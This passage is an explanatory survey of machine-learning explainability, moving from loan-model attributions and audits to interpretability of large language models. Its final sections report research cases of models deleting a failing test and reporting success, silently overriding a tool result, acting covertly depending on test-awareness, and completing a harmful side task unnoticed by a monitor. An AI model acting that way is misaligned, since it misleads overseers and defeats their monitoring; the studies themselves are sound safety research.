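LIME's inventors gave a real example of this with a classifier that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It was right on 94% of posts held back from training, but explaining one of its predictions exposed a problem that the accuracy figure didn't reveal. The influential words were "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

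A local explanation that reveals no problem proves much less. Ben's Shapley values are 0.3 for income and zero for debt and postcode, because his debt and postcode match the reference applicant's. An auditor who saw only Ben's explanation would conclude that the postcode played no part, but a different postcode would have got him the loan. Collecting anchors from the refused low-income applicants would not help much either. The anchor "low income, therefore refuse" is perfectly precise and covers 80% of all applicants, but it does not involve the postcode.

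Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, turned this intuition into theorems. They call an explanation informative if it lets the recipient rule out some behaviour on other inputs that the prediction alone left possible. What counts as possible depends on what the recipient already knows about the kind of model. Shapley values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, because a very deep tree can separate each case from all the others. The values for one applicant therefore place no limit on what the tree does with any finite set of other applicants. If the recipient knows that the tree has at most, say, five levels, the same values become informative.

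Counterfactuals and anchors follow the same pattern, with two exceptions. An anchor with 100% precision and the nearest counterfactual are always informative, because each describes a region in which the decision stays the same. But counterfactual software searches by trial and error, so it cannot guarantee that the counterfactual it finds is the nearest one.

Collecting more explanations does not remove the problem, since the negative results hold for any finite number of them. The standard is severe because Günther and colleagues ask what a recipient can exclude with certainty. They leave open how much a large sample might show with high probability. An auditor who examined 5,000 randomly chosen explanations and found no trace of the postcode would have some evidence, much as a financial auditor does after sampling invoices. The theorems also cover only data in tables, so they do not settle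 the matter for language models. They still imply that a company supplying a local explanation should also state how complex the model is, because otherwise the recipient cannot tell how widely the explanation applies.

A full global understanding of a model would also explain its individual predictions, as both Ribeiro and colleagues and Carrillo and colleagues observe. The table of eight applicant types does this. But practical global methods produce summaries, which lose individual cases. The surrogate that is right 95% of the time wrongly predicts that Ben will get his loan. The partial dependence for postcode is 0.14, but the postcode is worth 0.1 to a low-income applicant and 0.3 to Ben. A lender that owes Ben specific reasons under US credit law could not get them from either the surrogate or the partial dependence.

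So a refused applicant needs a local explanation, and an auditor checking for a forbidden rule needs a global one, preferably broken down by group. If the auditor had computed the postcode's effect separately for high-income and low-income applicants, the threefold difference would have been obvious.

### When methods disagree about the same model

The differences so far arose in a model whose every output was known. With a real model, there is no complete table of outputs for checking conflicting explanations. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) investigated how often such conflicts occur. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial firms. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The interviewees counted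 it as a disagreement when two methods picked different top inputs, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but they did not mind if only the raw numbers differed. One recalled a loan denial for which one explanation showed a past bankruptcy contributing to the denial and another showed it counting against the denial.

Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement among six methods, using four datasets and eight models. The methods were LIME, a version of SHAP and four techniques based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each input. One dataset held seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for multiple defendants, meaning that inputs near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was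 generally stronger on a set of 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 inputs each. It was stronger still for a model that classified news stories, where most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.

Some methods agreed more closely on images. LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored patches of the picture, but two of the gradient methods, which score individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. Disagreement for neural networks was similar to or stronger than that for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. This fits the later finding by Günther and colleagues that explanations are more dependable for simple models.

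In the last part of the study, some two dozen participants from universities and companies compared pairs of conflicting explanations for the defendant model and chose which to rely on. They picked SHAP in about two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it. In 86% of responses about how they resolve such conflicts, participants relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or did not know what to do. The group was small, and the researchers had picked the examples to show varying levels of agreement, so the percentages are only a rough guide. Still, they suggest that when a company presents one explanation, the choice of method may have had little to do with the model. A company that wanted to mislead could choose the method that gave the most favourable explanation.

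*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training a model so that different explanation methods agree about it. The developer can adjust how much the methods disagree. This would spare an auditor some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong, and the training changes the model that the auditor wanted explained.

Sarpong and Commey argue instead that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct, because the methods answer different questions. Each method depends on a choice about what it means for an input to be absent, what the case is compared with, which nearby cases count, or how credit passes through the model. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices. The lender's example supports them, since Ana's postcode was worth 0.2 against an applicant with no advantages and 0.3 against her twin in another postcode,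 and both figures are right. Their argument gives an auditor a reason to demand the reference point along with the numbers, but no way to decide which reference point suits the question.

### Limits that no better method will remove

Some of the trouble is mathematical. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods with two properties that their designers consider desirable. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's attribution depends only on that input's effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, have both properties.

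The theorem concerns the use of such attributions to infer how the model would respond to a change, such as whether a slightly lower debt would raise this applicant's score. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for reasonably flexible models, these inferences are in general no better than random guessing. For any attribution, there are infinitely many pairs of models that share it but behave in opposite ways near the case in question. A positive attribution for debt therefore does not mean that more debt would raise the score. Nor does an attribution of zero mean that debt is irrelevant, as the small example of Ben's postcode showed.

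This happens because the attributions must add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its output for a baseline. They therefore depend on the model's behaviour far from the applicant, which can outweigh its behaviour nearby. A plain gradient does not have this problem and is reliable for very small changes, but not for large ones.

Bilodeau and colleagues rule out a strong guarantee, one that would have to hold for every model in a large class, so attributions may still work for the model under audit, as they do for linear models. But the researchers also found failures on average, both in theory for random polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly to find out. To learn whether lower debt would have helped Ben, the lender can change his debt figure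 and run the model again.

A newer theorem concerns rankings of inputs by their importance to a whole model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, gave a computer-checked proof that when some inputs are correlated, no such ranking can be at once faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it ranks every input without ties. If two inputs carry much the same information, some training runs will produce a model that relies more on one and some a model that relies more on the other, and both models will predict equally well. A ranking that is faithful to each model must therefore change when the company retrains and gets the other model. When the two inputs are interchangeable, either order is equally likely.

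Caraker and colleagues found this kind of instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. They illustrate it with a credit model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income, which are often strongly correlated in lending data. If a lender retrained such a model 20 times on the same data, changing only the random starting point, SHAP could rank income first in about half the runs and the debt ratio first in the others. The main reason given in a refusal letter might then depend on chance.

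SHAP computes the right Shapley values for each retrained model, but the models themselves differ. Krishna and colleagues measured a separate problem, in which different methods disagreed about a single fixed model. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the importance scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where the inputs are interchangeable. In their tests, this cut reversals to below 1%. For an investor or auditor who wants to know what the lender's approach to scoring generally relies on, that average is better evidence than a ranking from one training run. It would be wrong to send to Ben, because his reasons have to come from the particular model used to refuse him.

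## Can an outsider check an explanation that the company supplies?

Ben has only the lender's word for the reasons in his refusal letter, and an auditor with a thousand such letters may be no better off. Günther and colleagues' theorems on uninformative explanations assume that the supplier computed each explanation correctly. If it didn't, the explanations might have nothing to do with the model. An outsider can sometimes find out, but only with a very large number of decisions, permission to query the model, or cryptography. An outsider who may query the model will often learn more by ignoring the explanations.

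### What the supplier gets to choose

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) separates cooperative settings from adversarial ones, in which the supplier and the recipient of an explanation have opposed interests. Engineers debugging their own model all want the most revealing explanation they can get. A bank that has refused a loan is better off with an explanation that nobody can contest, because a revealing one might help the applicant prove discrimination. A company under audit is often in the same position as the bank.

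Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model's decisions have no single correct explanation to compare the bank's version with, which would make this conflict more serious. They compare the problem to clustering, where statisticians can rule out silly ways of grouping data but cannot show which of two sensible groupings is right. A supplier can therefore pick a convenient explanation from many defensible ones without faking anything. It can do this by choosing the explanation method, the method's parameters, the exact shape of the model's decision boundary, and the reference data.

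To show how the choice of method affects an explanation, Bordt and colleagues trained a model made of many small decision trees on US census data and explained one income prediction in four ways. One version of SHAP attributed much of the prediction to the person's age, while a method based on counterfactuals attributed the most to capital gains. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports a similar disagreement in lending. SHAP and LIME agreed on eight of the ten most important inputs to a credit-risk model, but LIME ranked home ownership first and SHAP ranked it eleventh. A lender that reports only the main reasons could therefore mention home ownership or leave it out, depending on which method its software uses.

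The supplier can also change an explanation by adjusting the method's parameters. With LIME, it can set the number of altered copies as well as the width of the neighbourhood, and a counterfactual depends on how the software measures distance. Using a single counterfactual method on a standard set of German loan applicants, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person, and the bank has to send only one of them.

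Two models can be about equally accurate and still have differently shaped decision boundaries, the surfaces that separate cases with different outcomes, such as approvals and refusals. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) agreed on 94% of predictions, yet their SHAP explanations could differ even for a patient who received the same prediction from both. On the German loan data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another. So a company that chooses between two equally good models is also choosing which explanations it will give, and an examiner would struggle to fault that choice.

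Bordt and colleagues trained two linear models on measurements of breast tumours. They trained one properly, and it reached 96% accuracy. They trained the other on random labels, and it reached 36%. The SHAP explanations of the two models were hard to tell apart, so someone who read only the explanations might not have noticed that one model had learned nothing useful.

In the lender's case too, Ana's postcode was worth 0.2 or 0.3 depending on the reference data, which the lender chooses. Bordt and colleagues built a similar example with two population groups, in which changing the reference data from one group to everybody moved almost all the credit from one input to the other.

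These demonstrations used small public datasets. They show that suppliers have a lot of discretion, but not how often companies abuse it. Still, they are reason enough not to assume that an explanation is objective just because standard software produced it.

Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner must query the model to check whether an explanation even relates to it, and that an examiner who can send queries can use them to look for discrimination directly, with test cases they choose themselves. Full access to code and training data would let the examiner run more powerful tests and check whether the company had used a recognised explanation method with sensible settings, but not whether it had found the "correct" explanation. Bordt and colleagues limit their criticism to adversarial settings. They expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, although in 2022 they knew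 of no research that had tested this.

### How many decisions an auditor would need

Some outsiders cannot query the model. A consumer group might only have refusal letters collected from its members, or a regulator might only have a file of past decisions with their explanations. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how large such a collection must be to show whether the explanations match the model.

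They treat the explanation of a case x as a pair (Rₓ, gₓ). The region Rₓ is a set of cases that includes x, and gₓ is a simple rule that is supposed to reproduce the decisions of the model f inside that region. An anchor has this form. If the lender explains Ana's approval with "high income and favoured postcode", the region contains everyone who meets both conditions, and the rule is "approve". For LIME, the region is the neighbourhood and the rule is the weighted sum. The theorems do not cover SHAP, because it is unclear which region Shapley values describe.

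The *local loss* of an explanation is the share of cases in its region for which the rule gives the wrong decision:

L(x) = Pr[gₓ(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ in Rₓ]

Here x′ is a case drawn at random from the population. The auditor then chooses a threshold γ, such as 0.1, at which an explanation counts as bad. The *explainability loss* is the share of all cases that have bad explanations:

L_γ = Pr[L(x) ≥ γ]

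Suppose 3% of applicants receive an explanation whose rule is wrong for at least a tenth of its region. With γ = 0.1, the explainability loss is 3%. A plain average of the local losses would be less useful because it could not distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones.

The last factor is the *locality* λ, the share of the population covered by the smallest region. It matters because the auditor receives a random batch of cases and can check an explanation only against other cases in the batch that fall in its region. For the three-input lender, every applicant type has a perfectly accurate anchor that covers at least 10% of applicants, so 1,000 decisions would include about 100 cases for checking even the narrowest anchor. But if a region holds one case in a million, 1,000 decisions contain on average 0.001 other cases from it. If all the regions are that small, the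 auditor can expect to compare about one of the 1,000 explanations with a single other decision, and the company could have invented the other 999 without the auditor being able to tell. To have ten other cases in each region, the auditor would need about ten million decisions.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg turned this into a lower bound that applies to every possible auditing procedure. Let ε₁ be the leeway the auditor allows in the threshold γ, as a fraction of γ, and ε₂ the error the auditor accepts in the final estimate. Let ε be the larger of the two. For any auditor, there is a model and an explanation method with locality λ such that, if the number of cases n satisfies

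n ≤ c₀ / (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε))

the auditor's estimate is wrong with a probability of at least one third. The constants c₀ and c₁ do not depend on the data. For small ε, the bound grows roughly as 1/λ, so regions a thousand times smaller require about a thousand times as many decisions. The constants in the proof are conservative, which makes the formula a better guide to this rate of growth than to the exact size of an audit.

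An auditor cannot get around the bound by pooling small amounts of evidence from many regions, because the proof constructs models for which a few cases from a region carry no information about which model produced them. The bad cases can arise with ordinary data and simple explanations. Apart from some technical conditions, the theorem holds for any population in which at least one input, such as income, varies continuously, and the explanations it uses are anchors with box-shaped regions. It is still a worst-case result, meaning that each auditing procedure fails for some model, which might not be the model under audit.

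The upper bound comes from a simple procedure that splits the records in two and uses one half to check the explanations in the other. Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, it needs about

1/ε₂² + 1/(λ × γ² × ε₁²)

cases. With γ = 0.2 and ε₁ = 0.1, the second term is 25,000 when the smallest region covers 10% of the population and 2.5 billion when it covers one case in a million. Large regions therefore make an audit feasible, and small ones defeat it.

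It is harder to say how small the regions are in practice. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed an example in which the data lie on three concentric spheres. The model gives one label to the middle sphere and the other to the inner and outer spheres. A linear rule cuts space with a flat surface, so it can follow the curved boundary only within a small patch. For a case on the outer sphere, any explanation made of a ball-shaped region and a linear rule is either wrong for at least a sixth of the region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of inputs.

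| Number of inputs | Most that an accurate explanation can cover | Other cases expected in the region among 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 3 | At most 333 |
| 5 | 1 in 81 | At most 12 |
| 10 | 1 in 19,683 | At most 0.05 |
| 20 | 1 in 1.16 billion | At most 0.0000009 |

Twenty inputs is not many for a credit model. But real applicants' data does not lie on spheres, and it could be much easier to audit. For widely used methods, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg mostly argue from images, where an explanation of one picture tends to hardly apply to any other. They accept that anchors can be checked for tables with few inputs. To find out which situation applies, an auditor could ask the company what share of its cases falls in the region each explanation covers, a figure missing from most explanations.

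*Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) later gave theoretical support to the result about small regions. It studies how much data is needed to learn the average decision around each case, which an auditor of anchors has to estimate. Having many small regions that do not overlap increases the amount of data needed. Knowing the model exactly does not always help, because the averages also depend on how common each kind of case is. An auditor who receives a lender's model without data on its applicants could face this problem.

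Passing such an audit would prove little. Ana's anchor "high income and low debt" has a local loss of zero, yet it hides the effect of her postcode. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call a low loss necessary but not sufficient for trust. They conclude that a group of users who see only their own decisions and explanations can never guarantee that a model deserves trust, and recommend an auditor with more access.

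### What honest explanations are worth

An auditor who can choose the inputs does not have to wait for cases to turn up in a small region. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) examines whether explanations reduce the number of queries such an auditor needs. In its set-up, the company keeps its model hidden but answers each query with a decision and an explanation. The paper assumes that the auditor knows what kind of model it is and that the company always answers truthfully.

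The auditor has to find out whether a particular input, such as sex or postcode, ever changes a decision. Without explanations, the obvious method is to submit random pairs of applicants who are identical except for that input. If 1% of all such pairs get different decisions, testing about 300 pairs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that does.

With counterfactuals and a linear model, a single query is enough. For example, the lender's original formula refused the applicant with an income of $40,000, debt of $20,000 and one missed payment. If the inputs could take any value, the nearest point on the boundary would have about $1,380 more income, $2,070 less debt and 0.28 fewer missed payments. In the formula's units, these changes are in the ratio 2 : −3 : −4, the same as the parameters, because the shortest path to a linear model's boundary always runs in the direction of its parameters.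 If an input does not change in the counterfactual, its parameter is zero and the model ignores it.

The shortcut works only if the auditor knows that the model is linear and that the counterfactual is the nearest one. The model in the earlier example of the law students was a neural network, so a counterfactual that left race unchanged did not show that race was irrelevant.

Other explanations save fewer queries. In the worst case, the auditor learns no more from an anchor than from the decision alone. In experiments with more typical anchors on census data, the auditor needed less than half as many queries to learn a linear model's parameters to a given accuracy. For decision trees, Yadav and colleagues used the path through the tree as the explanation. On credit card default data, with a tree of 15 levels and 1,030 nodes, their auditor needed an average of 54 queries to discover that the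 model used the customer's sex, compared with 905 for random testing. On a dataset about forests, explanations cut the number of queries for the deepest tree from nine with random testing to two.

All of this depends on the company telling the truth. Yadav and colleagues say the auditor cannot detect whether the company answers the whole audit with a different model from the one it uses on customers. They suggest giving the model to a trusted third party, who would answer the auditor's queries.

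A company might also give true decisions but false explanations, for instance because the auditor already knows some of the decisions. The auditor can then test the explanations, but this can take many queries or a lot of computation. To check an anchor's stated precision, the auditor samples cases inside the anchor's region and queries the model on each. Measuring precision to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 queries, by the standard formula that Yadav and colleagues use. By comparison, about 300 random pairs would have been enough to find a 1% effect of the postcode. For a counterfactual, one query confirms that the changed case gets a different decision, but it can be computationally hard to confirm that no closer case also gets a different decision.

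Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend random testing without explanations when the company is likely to lie. Bordt and colleagues take a similar position, although the two papers seem at first to disagree about whether explanations help. Honest explanations can greatly reduce the work of an audit, but verifying them first may take as much work as they save.

### Proofs that the company ran the promised calculation

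Cryptography can replace part of the trust in the company. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets a bank prove it computed a LIME explanation correctly without revealing its model. The system has two components. A *commitment* is a short string that the bank publishes in advance. It fixes the model's parameters without disclosing them, so the bank cannot later substitute another model unnoticed. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement about hidden data is true while revealing nothing else about the data.

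When a customer applies, the bank sends a decision, an explanation and a proof. The customer's software checks the proof against the published commitment. If it passes, the bank used the committed model for both the decision and the explanation, and followed the agreed version of LIME. LIME's altered copies are random, and a bank that controlled the randomness could keep generating new sets until one gave an explanation it liked. The bank therefore commits to one secret number in advance, the customer supplies another, and the sum of the two determines the copies. To save time, the proof verifies only that the simple model the bank found is close enough to the best-fitting one, without repeating LIME's search.

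In tests on three standard datasets, including the German loan data, the bank needed at most about a minute and a half to produce a proof for a neural network, and the customer needed about 0.12 seconds to check it. The networks had only two layers of 16 units each, and each explanation used 300 altered copies. A variant that starts from the nearest point with a different decision took almost five minutes to prove.

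The proof requires the bank to disclose the model's architecture, though not its parameters. The bank still picks the model, the method and the width of the neighbourhood, but it can no longer change them from one customer to the next. An auditor would want to approve those settings before the bank commits to them. A company could still make a biased model's explanations look innocuous, and the proof would pass.

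Yadav and colleagues note that preventing this would require a further proof of how the company trained the model. Such proofs are advancing. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for language models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, but each time covers a single challenge of 512 tokens, and a training run processes far more text than that. Even with a complete proof of training, someone would still have to judge whether the training procedure was acceptable.

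For large language models, the most advanced systems prove outputs rather than explanations. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves that a model with 32 billion parameters produced a given text from a given prompt. On one graphics processor, a proof for 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds and costs about six cents. If someone used LIME to explain an answer, with 300 altered prompts of that length, proving the outputs alone would take nearly eight hours on that processor and cost about $19, which is slow but feasible for an audit.

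Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for this system. Its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's parameters, so it suits models whose parameters are already public. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that Solberg describes, hides the parameters and works on a model with 400.7 billion of them, but by default each proof checks only one token. Both systems replace the original model with a version that uses only whole-number arithmetic. In Solberg's tests on one model, the two versions gave the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. The company would have to serve the whole-number version to its customers for the proofs to apply to the model they use.

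*XAudit* does not prevent a company from answering the auditor with a substitute model. Proofs of outputs could still prevent this, but only if customers' answers carry proofs tied to the same commitment as the auditor's. Otherwise, the company can commit to one model for the audit and use another for everyone else. Secure hardware can also attest to which code ran, as long as the auditor trusts the hardware.

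A company can also use a proof to report a test result without explaining the model. *ZK-SR117* (2026) presents a design for proving fair-lending statistics in zero knowledge, tested on 409,905 US home-loan decisions from 2022. The credit model was very simple, and its four inputs were income, loan amount and two debt ratios. With a system like this, a regulator could verify a lender's figure for the gap in approval rates between two groups without seeing the model or relying on the lender's account of how it works. The regulator would still need other evidence that the lender had included all of its real decisions in the calculation.

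## How much of a large language model can its developer explain?

A frontier developer has all the access that Ben and his auditor lacked. Its researchers can often work out what a model computed at one point in a text, and can sometimes change the result. They still cannot fully explain how the model behaves, and most of their methods have known errors that an auditor or investor should ask about.

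### Why scores for input features do not carry over

The lender's three inputs mean the same thing for every applicant, but a language model's inputs are tokens, and the effect of a token such as "not" depends on the words around it. An exact Shapley calculation for the lender compares 2³ = 8 groups of inputs. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ groups, which is too many to compare, so software can only estimate the scores from a sample. Deleting tokens to form these groups also produces text that nobody would write, so the scores partly reflect how the model responds to gibberish.

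The output also makes a language model hard to explain. The lender's model produces one score, whereas a language model makes 1,000 predictions to write a 1,000-token answer. Scoring every earlier token's effect on every later one would give about 1.5 million numbers. Each number would describe an effect on a single token, but an investor who asks why the model advised against a merger is asking about the advice as a whole.

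The cause of a model's answer sometimes lies in its training data rather than in the prompt. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) investigates early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. One such prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They eventually found faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language. Scores for the words of the prompt could not have led them to these examples, but they were able to find them through the model's activations, which contained signs of "Russian" well before the word "vodka".

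### Probes and sparse features

A probe is a small classifier meant to detect one concept in a model's activations. Researchers write pairs of prompts that differ only in that concept, such as the same situation with and without a statement that it is a test. They record the activations, average them separately for the prompts with and without the concept, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction, and the probe scores a new activation by how far it extends in that direction.

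If activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) with the statement and (3, 2) without it, the direction would be their difference, (2, 0). A new activation of (6, 9) would score 2 × 6 + 0 × 9 = 12. The probe would flag it because 12 is above 8, the midpoint between the averages' scores of 10 and 6. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is still fast enough to run on a great deal of text.

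A probe finds only what someone thought to look for, and it may respond to something that merely accompanies the concept, such as the word "test". Anthropic built such a probe for Claude Mythos Preview and described it in the model's system card, the report a developer publishes about a model's tests, risks and safeguards when it releases the model. The probe was noisy, and its scores correlated only weakly with those of a second method, which translates activations into text. Nobody knows the right answer, so the weak correlation does not show which method was wrong.

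Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers try steering, which means adding the direction to the activations or subtracting it while the model runs, and check whether the output changes.

Sparse autoencoders remove the need to choose a concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation h from a few of them:

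h ≈ ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is its strength and b is a constant. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × Σ|fᵢ|

The first term is the error in the reconstructed activation. The second penalises the strengths, so that most of them are zero for any given activation. A larger λ leaves fewer active features to interpret but makes the reconstruction less accurate.

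The features come without names, so researchers label each one by reading the passages on which it is most active. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) warns that a label that performs well may fail when the data change. The dictionary can also lack the feature that matters. In one training task, Mythos Preview had instructions to make five failing tests pass without modifying the test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and then reported success without mentioning the deletion. Anthropic found that a feature related to self-aware rule-breaking became active during the deletion. It found no feature for reasoning about a grader, although the text-based method indicated such reasoning at about 10% of the tokens.

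Anthropic suspects that its dictionary was too small to have learned the feature. The text-based method might have been wrong instead, but the task's instructions mentioned a reward for passing tests, so it would not be surprising if the model had some internal trace of grading. Either way, failing to find a feature for deception is weak evidence that a model is not deceptive.

### Attribution graphs

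An attribution graph is meant to show how a model's features affect one another and, eventually, its output. The researcher picks one prompt and one completion, records which features are active, and uses gradients to estimate how strongly each feature affects later features and the completion. The researcher then removes the weak links, labels what is left and, ideally, tests the graph by changing some of the features.

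Tracing these links through the original layers is difficult. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an interpretable feature usually combines very many units, each with its own non-linear function, so the resulting circuit can be too large to use. They instead train a transcoder, a wider layer with few units active at a time, to imitate the original layer, and trace the links through the transcoder. Like a surrogate tree, the resulting graph is accurate only where the imitation is accurate.

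Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give an example of a useful graph. A user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The graph shows that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model processed the question, before it called the tool. The final answer depended on both this early result and the tool's output, but more on the early result.

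This is a good local explanation because it identifies a cause that the answer concealed, and a separate text-based reading of the activations supported it. But it explains only one completion. To learn how often the model overrides its tools, the developer would have to examine many transcripts, and it could simply count the cases where the model's reported result differs from the tool's.

Graphs also leave out whatever the features failed to reconstruct. If the named features accounted for 60% of the influence on an answer and an unexplained remainder for 40%, the graph could show a real cause and miss a larger one. A developer that offers a graph as evidence should state the size of this remainder and how many other prompts it tried before finding one with a readable graph.

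### Turning activations into text

Features and graphs need expert interpretation, whereas a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a model's activations in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a single activation in the place where a word would normally go and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, uses only that description to estimate the original activation. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that allow a close reconstruction.

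The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where ĥ is the reconstructed activation and h̄ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

The 60–80% figure measures how accurately the activations at one layer can be reconstructed from their descriptions, but an investor could easily misread it as the share of the model that the developer can explain. The missing 20–40% might include whatever determined the model's answer, and a description can help reconstruct the activations even if some of its sentences are false.

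The training objective does not require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. To get readable text, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model. They also checked whether the verbalizer's wording contained a hidden code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced the reconstruction score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning.

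Better evidence comes from editing a description and seeing how the model's output changes. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", Opus 4.6 normally completed the couplet with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of its activations at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the references to rabbits with references to mice, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, and some of the completions were odd.

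The main fault of NLAs is that they make things up. An NLA's description of a passage about Korean historical records wrongly stated that the passage cited a particular chronicle. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and a claim that recurred at several neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. Anyone can check a claim about a passage by reading the passage, but that does not work for a claim that the model was "trying to avoid suspicion".

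More training may not reduce the false claims, whose rate stayed roughly flat in the Claude models. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that on three families of open models, unsupported details increased with training even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. A different training objective limited that increase while keeping the descriptions useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether NLAs could reveal that a hint had misled a model or that the model had fabricated something without saying so. Every test score improved early in training, but some later got worse. Their extensions, which draw on several layers and positions at once, improved the scores and reduced false claims.

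*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a related tool, the activation oracle, which answers a specific question about an activation. This is convenient for an auditor with a checklist, but the question can suggest the answer. In tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, simple rewording of the question changed the oracles' scores by up to ten percentage points in either direction, and the oracles sometimes gave made-up reasons very confidently.

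Verbalizers are themselves language models, so a developer that uses one is explaining one opaque model with another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could infer things that the activation does not contain. It could also miss information that the model cannot put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden backdoor. Computation also limits their use. At 500 tokens per activation, describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes five million tokens, and the researchers consider longer transcripts impractical to read in full this way.

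### The chain of thought

Reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before an answer, requires no special tools. This text is also part of the computation, because the model uses its earlier tokens to produce each new one. It might therefore be a more faithful explanation than one the model writes afterwards.

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning influences its actions by editing that reasoning. Apollo Research, a company that tests frontier models for deception, and OpenAI jointly removed passages in which OpenAI's o3 model considered whether it was being tested. According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In another comparison, inserting such passages reduced the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. The written reasoning evidently influenced what o3 did, but the rate did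 not fall to zero in either case, so the passages were only one influence among others.

Reasoning text can also help a monitor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, describes a test in which researchers instructed the model to complete a harmful side task without a monitoring model noticing. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about 25% of attempts when the monitor could not read its reasoning, and in 16–17% when it could. The researchers had searched for prompts that made the model as stealthy as possible, so these are not rates for normal use. The results suggest that the reasoning text is informative but far from complete.

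A model may not need to write much reasoning. In a similar test on real Linux machines, with extended reasoning switched off and a limit of one short sentence per turn, Mythos 5.1 completed the side task in about half of its attempts. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling the content of its reasoning text.

To measure how often a chain of thought omits the real cause of an answer, researchers have to know that cause independently, for example by introducing it themselves. In a small experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while its instructions stated that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the reward statement was removed, it always gave an odd number. The effect changed with minor details of the prompt, and the researchers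 could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

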